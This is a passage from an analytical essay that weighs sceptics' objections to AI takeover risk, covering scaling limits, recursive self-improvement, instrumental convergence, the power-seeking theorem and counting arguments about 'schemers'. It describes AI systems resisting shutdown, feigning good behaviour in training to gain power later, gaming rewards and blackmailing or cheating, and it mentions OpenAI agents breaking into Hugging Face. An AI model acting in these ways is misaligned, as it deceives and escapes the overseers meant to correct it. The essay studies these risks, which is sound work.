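Alexander replies that he doesn't need anything that precise. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and thinks the series will pass people at some point. He cites a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size isn't a single quantity either, since a snake is long but not tall, and one person can be tall and thin while another is short and fat. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander argues that vague words cause trouble only in close cases.

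Alexander also offers statistical evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that IQ tests rely on. He says researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores.

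Ruan and colleagues compared language models' scores on a range of tests. If the skills tested were unrelated, a model's grammar score would not help predict its programming score, and describing each model would take many numbers. They found that one number per model reproduces about four fifths of the variation in the scores. A model that is better at one of these tests is usually better at the rest.

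The 80% figure isn't enough to establish Alexander's case for superintelligence, though. A task that every model fails contributes no variation, so it couldn't have lowered the figure, and neither could an ability that nobody has found a way to test. The factor also describes differences among models, not between models and people. And scores might rise together because developers give their larger models more of everything, just as a rich hospital tends to have both a better heart unit and a better eye clinic. That last explanation is consistent with Alexander's argument, since he claims only that the same process keeps improving all the skills. But it means that the factor need not be a single inner faculty. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g* have primed people to imagine a single scale for all species and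 machines.

Some researchers define intelligence in a way that test scores alone can't satisfy. As Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* explains, the AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because heavy training can make a system look able when it cannot generalise. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests with this in mind, and the third version puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5% at the release in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, and 99.9% on another that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Scores have therefore risen quickly even on the kind of test meant to meet this objection.

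Alexander accepts that machines are currently better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects continued improvement to lift even their weakest abilities past the human level. Continued improvement doesn't guarantee this, because a score that goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5, halving the gap to 100 each time, will improve forever and never reach 101. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling just below human ability. He seems right about this. "Intelligence is many things" is a good reason to ask which abilities a machine will have, but no reason to think it will lack the dangerous ones. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is a stronger objection, because even a clever machine can't skip them.

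### Whether language models are the wrong road

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks machines could in principle be as intelligent as people, but that the industry is taking the wrong approach to building them. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that text leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching the physical world, and that machines need to learn a model of that world and use it to plan.

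LeCun has also argued that a system that writes one word at a time will eventually go wrong. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. It will complete 100 steps in 37% of its attempts, but 1,000 steps in only about one attempt in 23,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the system can't recover from a mistake. Programmers make mistakes constantly and still finish long programs, because they run the code, see what breaks and fix it, as present AI agents also do. The length of the tasks these agents can complete depends on how often they notice their errors, which the calculation leaves out.

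Gary Marcus, whose reply to Coxon appears above, has long held that neural networks must be combined with explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably. In 2022 he joined an argument about whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalled that Pinker, Marcus and two others were on the whole more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In one blunder, GPT-3 failed to count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right, and GPT-4 did.

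Marcus could still be right about what language models lack. Developers now sell systems that also write and run programs, search for information and check proofs with formal software, which follows explicit rules. Some of this looks like the combination Marcus recommended. If it is, his diagnosis offers little reassurance about the future, since companies can add the missing parts to their language models without starting again.

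The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the bluntest claim of the four, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* just after the Anthropic employees spoke out in September 2026. If superintelligence is possible, he thinks it is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He points out that the programs that beat people at games, drive cars and predict the shapes of proteins have little to do with language models. But he doesn't name the missing innovations or say how anyone could tell when they had arrived. One reader of his post asked why they should take long when ARC-AGI-3, a test that every leading model had failed early in the year, had been beaten by September.

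Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a Princeton mathematician who works on black holes, accepts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AI has produced impressive proofs, but denies that it has shown it can invent new concepts and theories. He illustrates the difference with two results about polynomial equations. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks that AI can do the kind of work Abel did when people have already stated the problem and developed the tools, but that nobody has shown it doing what Galois did.

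Klainerman gives two reasons for his doubt. Language models learn from finished texts, which leave out most of the thinking that led to them. Training also needs a loss function, a formula that measures how far the system is from its target, and he asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics.

Natural selection had no loss function for discovering calculus either. It rewarded leaving descendants, yet it produced Newton and Leibniz. So a training process can produce abilities that its measure of success doesn't include. This doesn't show that training language models will do so, or that it won't take a very long time. Klainerman also holds that the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world, and he doubts that attributes such as taste and intuition reduce to algorithms. Those views give a reason to expect a permanent limit on AI, but without them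 his argument is mainly about what AI has not done yet.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees with Klainerman. In July 2026 he predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He meant conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, so his prediction covers the ability in dispute. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. Mathematicians should be able to settle the matter by seeing whether they adopt and build on a definition or theory that an AI produced.

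### Whether AI research will feed on itself

Good's intelligence explosion needs more than a machine that can improve some part of itself, and Klainerman separates several achievements that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people had designed the framework in which it learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at producing further changes. AlphaEvolve looks for better algorithms, including some that help train the language model it runs on. Klainerman says none of these comes close to a general intelligence that keeps accelerating by itself. He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory, where chemists have produced many of the parts of a cell but can't get them to sustain one another.

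In a simple model, the answer depends on *r*, the number of times AI capability doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Capability here means how much research the AI can do in a month. If *r* = 1, doubling the total effort doubles capability. If AI does all the research, doubling its capability also doubles the speed of research.

To double capability once, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but the AI now works twice as fast. Dividing by two gives the change in the time needed:

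time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much work as the one before but takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work. The work then grows faster than the AI's capacity to do it, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take if the first took a year.

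| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 years |

Above *r* = 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period. At *r* = 1.2, that period is a little over nine years if the first doubling takes a year. Nothing real doubles infinitely often, so this only means that progress would accelerate until the model stopped applying. A runaway would not necessarily be sudden, and how sudden it was would depend a great deal on the first doubling. If that took a month, the whole period would be a little over nine months.

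The lowest and highest values in the table are the ends of the range for *r* that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used in a 2025 analysis for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. It includes both a runaway and near-stagnation, so these estimates alone don't justify being sure of either.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders have given too little evidence for the growth it assumes. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times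 as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

However, ideas can become harder to find without preventing a runaway. They become harder to find in every row of the table, including the fast ones. Chip density doubled about every two years over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, or more than twenty times in total. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is only a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an *r* of about 5. If chips had designed their successors and nothing else had held them back, chip density, Thorstad's example, would have been a runaway.

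Thorstad has a better reason for doubt, which is that results can improve much more slowly than computing power grows. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement. The same would be true of AI if intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, as Altman says, because each doubling of resources would add only a fixed amount of intelligence. A thousandfold increase in efficiency might then amount to ten modest steps. Altman also claims that the economic value of each step grows enormously, which is harder to establish. Pinker's question about what the scale measures matters here after all, because software could rapidly become more efficient without a similar gain in its ability to cure diseases or win wars.

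The model also assumes that AI can speed up every part of research. Imagine a ten-month project with eight months of thinking and programming and two months of waiting for experiments to run. An infinitely fast thinker would still need the two months, so the project would go only five times faster. Experiments in training AI need computing power, and new chips need factories, which take years to build. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment applies most strongly here. Researchers who expect a runaway reply that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and that a cleverer researcher would need fewer of them. Both effects are plausible, but nobody knows whether they would be enough. The value of *r* might also fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, so a runaway could start and then die out.

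A weaker argument for slow progress is that no intelligence explosion has happened. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, notes that no system had shown sustained self-improvement by November 2025. He adds that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top, regardless of how fast their abilities were improving. The absence of an explosion isn't very informative either, because the feedback in the model begins only once AI does most of the research, and people were still doing most of it in the period El Louadi studied.

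### Predictions that failed and limits that remain

Sceptics have a poor recent record of predicting what language models could do. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted further progress at the time of GPT-2 in 2019, again in 2022, and again in 2023, when he noted that models couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Each time, the next generation of models could handle his examples. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in September that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

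Mathematics has changed even faster. In July 2025 the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Klainerman says that, by some accounts, the work took as many as 10,000 agents. On 6 October the company released hundreds more manuscripts. Mathematicians had not finished checking them, but Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct.

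Anyone who said in 2023 that language models could never do serious mathematics was wrong. These results have not so far refuted Klainerman's narrower claim. He finds the Navier–Stokes solution technically impressive but thinks it teaches little about real fluids, because it describes highly unphysical flows that would probably fall apart at the slightest disturbance. He would rather know whether fluids behave smoothly from nearly all starting conditions, a problem he says is still far beyond both people and AI. He also notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who developed a research programme with Alpöge and with AI assistance, credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind it.

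*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in AI research. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models already have successors. Still, this kind of limit matters most for the feedback model. If agents can write the code but people still have to judge whether the research is any good, the time people take to judge it limits how much faster research can go, as the two months of waiting do in the ten-month project.

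Some people who expected superintelligence have also predicted badly. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the most likely year for its crucial developments, though the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, observed in late November that 2027 was about six weeks away. The *AI 2027* forecast hasn't failed yet, and the sceptics' errors don't make it more likely to succeed. Pinker, Marcus and others were wrong about whether models could learn particular tasks within a few years, so it is reasonable to trust them less when they name another such task. But whether AI can supply the ideas for its own improvement is a different kind of question, and nobody on either side has a track record of answering it.

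### Why a later date does not mean a safer machine

As most of their holders state them, these doubts don't rule out the danger entirely. To do that, Pinker's view of intelligence would have to imply that machines will always lack some ability they need to overpower people, even when many of them work together. The objection to language models would have to imply that nobody will find a better method or add the missing parts to the present one. Even if *r* is below 1, or experiments hold research back, people could still reach superintelligence gradually.

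Most of these sceptics question when or how superintelligence will be built, and their doubts don't bear on what it would do once it existed. LeCun wants to build machines of human-level intelligence by another route, and Marcus expects superintelligence eventually. In Carlsmith's estimate, for example, lowering the 65% probability of capable agents by 2070 to 10%, and keeping his other numbers, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 5.1% to 0.8%. But the chance of catastrophe if the agents do become possible stays at 7.9%. Pinker separately argues that the scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, an objection that would apply whenever the machine arrived.

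Delay may still be valuable because it gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI, and slow progress gives people more warnings and more chances to act on them. Somebody who expects superintelligence in 2100 can reasonably be less worried than somebody who expects it in 2030, provided people use the extra time.

People who doubt superintelligence can still distrust the companies pursuing it. Newport calls OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face attack reckless, and he attributes the risks the company took to its belief that it was racing towards superintelligence. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the laboratories carry on as they are, and he wants outside intervention to stop them. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, according to IT之家, and wants independent oversight and human control. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn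 Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, points out that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it.

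## Doubts that a machine would want power or do harm

Someone can expect superintelligence within a few years and still expect it to leave people alone. A machine that could take over would also need a reason to do so, and sceptics have five main objections to the claim that it would have one. These objections concern premises 3 and 4 of the standard case: that a superintelligence's aims will probably differ from the ones its developers intended, and that most such aims would give it a reason to gain power.

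### No instinct to dominate

In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In their view, the two go together in humans because humans are social primates whose ancestors tended to leave more descendants if they rose in the group, and machines don't have that history. Pinker similarly argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends have to come from somewhere else. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is serious, lists about 35 sceptical objections in his survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). One is that drives for survival and control don't just appear, so somebody would have to program them in.

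The best reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with no drive for power could still seek it if power helped with what it was already trying to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off.

This reply seems right. Pinker's separation of means from ends even supports half of the case for danger, since it implies that a very intelligent machine could have almost any ends. But the coffee example doesn't show how far the robot would go. It might lock the kitchen door to keep people away from the switch, or it might give up on the coffee because it cares more about not locking people in. The usefulness of staying switched on gives the robot one reason to resist, but other reasons may outweigh it.

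An article in Persuasion rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals" and decide to exterminate humanity. The standard case for the danger doesn't depend on that idea, because it concerns goals that training instils by accident and that the machine would then keep.

LeCun, Zador and Pinker therefore have a good answer to the malice scenario, but much less of one to the indifference scenario.

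### Too clever for a foolish goal

Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world and stupid enough to turn it into paperclips. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon develop this into a dilemma, arguing that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Bostrom defines superintelligence as outdoing people in virtually every domain, which is *general* intelligence. When he claims that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, he means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end.

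A chess program has instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because its reasoning is confined to the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that it could win by getting rid of its opponent. People can step back from a task in this way. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can step back far enough to think of killing its opponent could not also ask whether winning is worth it.

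Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. People who fear superintelligence expect such a machine to have thoughts like "I can win if I bribe the human, so I will rob a bank," but they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second. They argue that if a machine is general enough to be dangerous, substantial new arguments are needed for orthogonality, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal.

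Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think all of these thoughts without acting on them. If a paperclip maximiser wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would normally keep the goal it had.

Häggström does describe a case in which a paperclip-maximizing machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine makes preserving ecosystems its goal, and offers a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine agrees for the sake of paperclips.

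In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) separates understanding from motivation. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning, but argues that it could write the best papers in ethics and still not care about doing what they recommend.

Some philosophers would deny that this is possible. Moral internalism, in its strong form, holds that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling some motivation to do it. If that is true, and if there are also objective moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent mind can discover, then a superintelligence would discover them and feel some motivation to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.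 Dung notes, however, that people who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second.

Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that he is making sincere moral judgements when he uses moral words. They could say the same of a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which, as Dung observes, "is not comforting".

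Dung also points to reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to score well on almost any measure. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended, and they did not stop as they became more skilful. But he leaves open whether training a system on just any measure could enable it to handle the whole range of real-world tasks. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

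If Railton is right, intelligence and decent goals will tend to go together in practice, a possibility that Carlsmith left open. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for arguing that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then treating it as likely. The criticism is fair to many popular versions of the argument. Häggström and Dung have a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would *have* to be moral, but they don't show that it would usually be immoral.

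Häggström and Dung both have to explain why people revise their deepest aims but machines would not. Häggström suggests that people change their minds partly because they don't know what they want. Dung compares a machine's final goal to the human drive for food, which nobody revises. But hunger strikers override that drive, even if they still feel it. Today's models may have many half-formed, conflicting aims, as people do, rather than the paperclip machine's single fixed goal. If so, reflection could change what they pursue, though not necessarily for the better.

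Some also hope that an intelligent machine would see that it benefits from cooperation. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered this and two other ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour, and judged all three insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately provide for them. A machine benefits from cooperating as long as the other side has something to offer or can retaliate, but a superintelligence might not need people for long.

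Müller and Cannon's objection is also hard to reconcile with the objection that machines would lack drives. Pinker says that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but a machine that reasons its way out of a foolish goal gets a better one from its intelligence. A sceptic can hope that one of these objections is right, but can't consistently rely on both.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

LeCun and Pinker suspect that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human psychology onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite both men in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and respond with mathematics. They study a simplified world with a finite number of states, each of which has a reward. In each state, a machine chooses an action, which leads to another state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy is one that earns the most reward in the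 long run.

Suppose a machine can either let an engineer shut it down for good or stay on and then settle permanently into any one of three outcomes. Nobody knows what it values, so we can assign shutdown and the three other outcomes independent random values between 0 and 1. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best. Three of them require staying on, so an optimal machine will stay on three times in four, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. If staying on led to a choice of a thousand outcomes, it would accept shutdown about once in a thousand times.

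Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well a machine in it could do, on average, across many possible goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward obtainable from there − reward for being there now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The fraction in front turns a total over time into a reward per step. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three such values.

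The theorem doesn't require random values. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of them the highest value goes to an outcome that can be reached only by staying on, and in the other six it goes to shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one choice leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything a second choice leads to, then whatever the values are, at least as many arrangements of them favour the first choice as favour the second. This is what they mean by saying that "most" goals favour keeping options open.

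"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" doesn't claim to prove that trained machines will seize power. It leaves it to later work to extend the result from optimal policies to the ones that networks actually learn. It only conjectures that far-sighted optimal machines would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Alexander Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli later addressed one gap between the theorem and real machines by extending the result to some machines that aren't optimal, such as one that picks at random among all the plans it considers good enough.

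Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points to a larger gap. The theorem compares a machine with imaginary versions of itself whose values have been shuffled. This reveals little about how the machine will act, because it acts on the values it has. The comparison might still matter if training picked values more or less at random, but developers train for some things and against others.

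Suppose that in the small example, training makes the machine value obeying a request to shut down, which adds a fixed bonus to the value of that outcome.

| Bonus for obeying | Chance that the machine prefers to stay on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0% |

With a bonus of 1, the machine accepts shutdown however many other outcomes there are, since none of them can be worth more than 1. But for a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, an outcome's value has no upper limit, so enough paperclips would outweigh any fixed bonus. Neither the example nor a count of outcomes shows whether developers can reliably instil the bonus, or whether the machine's other aims would be limited or open-ended.

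Thorstad similarly argues that a machine might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The case for danger requires an even stronger claim, that many machines would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own. As he notes, "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even a machine that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

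He also tries to show that the theorem proves too much. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states that the machine can never leave. In the small example, Dreamland might have four states, in which the machine counts sheep, goats, cows or pigs. Four of the seven outcomes now lie in Dreamland, so most arrangements of the values favour going there, and adding more states to Dreamland would make the machine still more likely to choose it. If the theorem predicted real behaviour, this would be an easy way to make AI safe.

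Defenders can reply that a sensible machine would see counting goats as much the same as counting sheep. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but says it abandons the counting on which the theorem rests. He seems right. Most goals people can think of, such as making paperclips or curing diseases, concern the world outside Dreamland, and that is a good reason to expect a machine to stay out. But this reason depends on which goals machines are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to work without assumptions about that.

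The philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine machines with randomly chosen desires. He too found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but concluded that such biases give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might reduce a machine's options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with.

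Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the best answer to this. He finds some truth in the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power, but thinks it may not predict much, because often nobody can tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the machine wants. The claim predicts more, he argues, about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would give them almost any option they could want, whatever their goals. If so, the machines people fear could have a strong tendency to seek power even if ordinary machines have only a weak one.

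### Counting the minds that training could produce

A different counting argument concerns training. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith discussed *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could lead a machine to scheme, since a machine that wanted to make paperclips, staples or mathematical proofs could protect that goal by pretending to be good. Far fewer goals would make a machine want to behave well. If there are many more possible schemers than machines that want to behave well, training may usually produce a schemer.

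Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this inference in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, arguing that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. If a network has been trained on the right answers to ten of 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten. All of them fit the training data, but only one is completely correct. Somebody who treated them as equally likely would expect the network to do no better than chance on the new questions. Real networks often do much better, because training favours some patterns over others.

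SE Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, compares the counting argument to the creationist argument that life could never have found the useful proteins because nearly all possible proteins are useless. But natural selection doesn't draw proteins at random, and training doesn't draw minds at random either.

Defenders of the argument reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted how many settings of a network's billions of numbers produce each pattern of answers. Far more settings may produce a simple pattern than any particular complicated one, and if so, this count correctly predicts that networks learn. The dispute then depends on whether more settings produce schemers or honest systems, or on which of the two training reaches more easily. No one knows how to calculate either for a large model.

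The comparison with proteins also has a weakness. Natural selection finds useful proteins because useless ones do worse, but a competent schemer does just as well in training as an honest system. Carlsmith himself relied on what he called a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He thought scheming deserved substantial weight because so many goals would lead to it, and he put its probability at about 25% when fairly ordinary methods are used to train systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

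Belrose and Pope are right that counting possibilities shows nothing until someone explains why they are about equally likely. Anyone who thought scheming nearly certain because of such a count should be less confident. But the failure of this argument doesn't show that systems will be honest. Networks' success on new questions is some reason to expect good behaviour in ordinary new situations, but a much weaker reason to expect it when a system might behave differently because it knows nobody is testing it.

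### Human norms and the demand for a test

The most recent of the five objections is that present models already have more or less human values, and that believers in doom have framed their theory so that this evidence cannot count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they open the essay by remarking that critics accuse their work of endangering the world.

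Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce alien preferences, and cite as evidence cases in which models blackmailed, cheated, flattered users or made antisemitic remarks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all recognisably human, as one would expect from a system that learned from human writing, and that most of them are rare.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that machines should follow the aims of their training more closely than people follow the "aims" of evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like upbringing than like evolution. Someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

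A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objects that although developers may be able to adjust every connection in a network, they do it with a simple score and an automatic update rule. The commenter argues that both could easily fit into a genome, and that choosing a score largely by intuition gives developers very little fine control. This is a good point about control, although developers, unlike evolution, can still change a model's training examples when they dislike the result.

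Russell imagined a superintelligence that obeys an order to cure cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours and experimenting on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would do what Russell described. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Gyges quotes a similar argument from the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that models learn human values "mostly 'for free'" because people discuss their values so much.

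This is good evidence that models understand what people want, and it counts heavily against stories in which a superintelligence misreads a simple order. But as Dung's example of the ethics professor shows, a model can explain why giving people tumours is wrong without that explanation guiding its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly.

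Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Nobody would believe she was planning to poison everyone without specific evidence, even if somebody claimed that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. But people know much more about coworkers, who have brains like their own and almost never poison anyone, than about what motivates a language model. Millions of daily conversations supply some of the missing experience, though so far only with systems that could not have taken over if they had tried.

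Another reader points out that human values aren't necessarily safe. A single person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because they would have selfish preferences and face no checks. Barnett and colleagues would presumably answer that power won't arrive all at once. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world either. They expect machines to have only partial power for a long time, during which people can find and correct faults.

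They call the theory untestable for two reasons. The first is that believers never made clear predictions and instead explained every new finding afterwards. Gyges adds that believers should have revised their views once it turned out that computers could understand human intentions, and that the leading models need far too much computing power to appear unnoticed in somebody's basement. The second is that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence can't be tested until it is too late.

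One reply is that people who fear AI did predict that systems would exploit badly chosen rewards. But another commenter under the essay notes that researchers had already seen this in the 1990s. In a 1998 experiment, the designers of a simulated cyclist rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Everyone in the field would have made the same prediction, so it is little evidence for a theory that only some of them hold.

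The better reply is that an argument can be sound even if nobody can test its conclusion safely. In the 1940s, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this, so they calculated that it would not. They could trust the calculation because laboratory experiments supported the physics behind it. Barnett and colleagues ask for similar evidence. They say they don't need to see an unfriendly superintelligence, only a theory whose other predictions have held up. The theory that training instils alien preferences doesn't yet meet that standard.

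The optimistic theory is hard to test too. If blackmail and antisemitism by AI systems count as evidence that they have human motives, it is hard to think of any harmful behaviour that would count against the theory, since people have done nearly everything harmful, including seizing power. Nor can anyone test in advance whether a machine would keep behaving well once it could win against humans. Researchers can already test narrower questions, such as whether models resist attempts to change their aims or behave differently when they think nobody is watching. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

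### What would defeat the argument

Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for the danger, but they add that they may have made a mistake and consider the risk worth investigating because so much is at stake. They don't claim that moral insight would be certain to restrain any sufficiently intelligent mind. If that were certain, neither malice nor indifference would lead a superintelligence to catastrophe, and the other objections would be unnecessary.

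The coffee robot shows that a machine pursuing a goal can seek power without an evolved instinct to do so. The objection that machines lack evolved drives therefore does not rule out power-seeking in machines that pursue goals.

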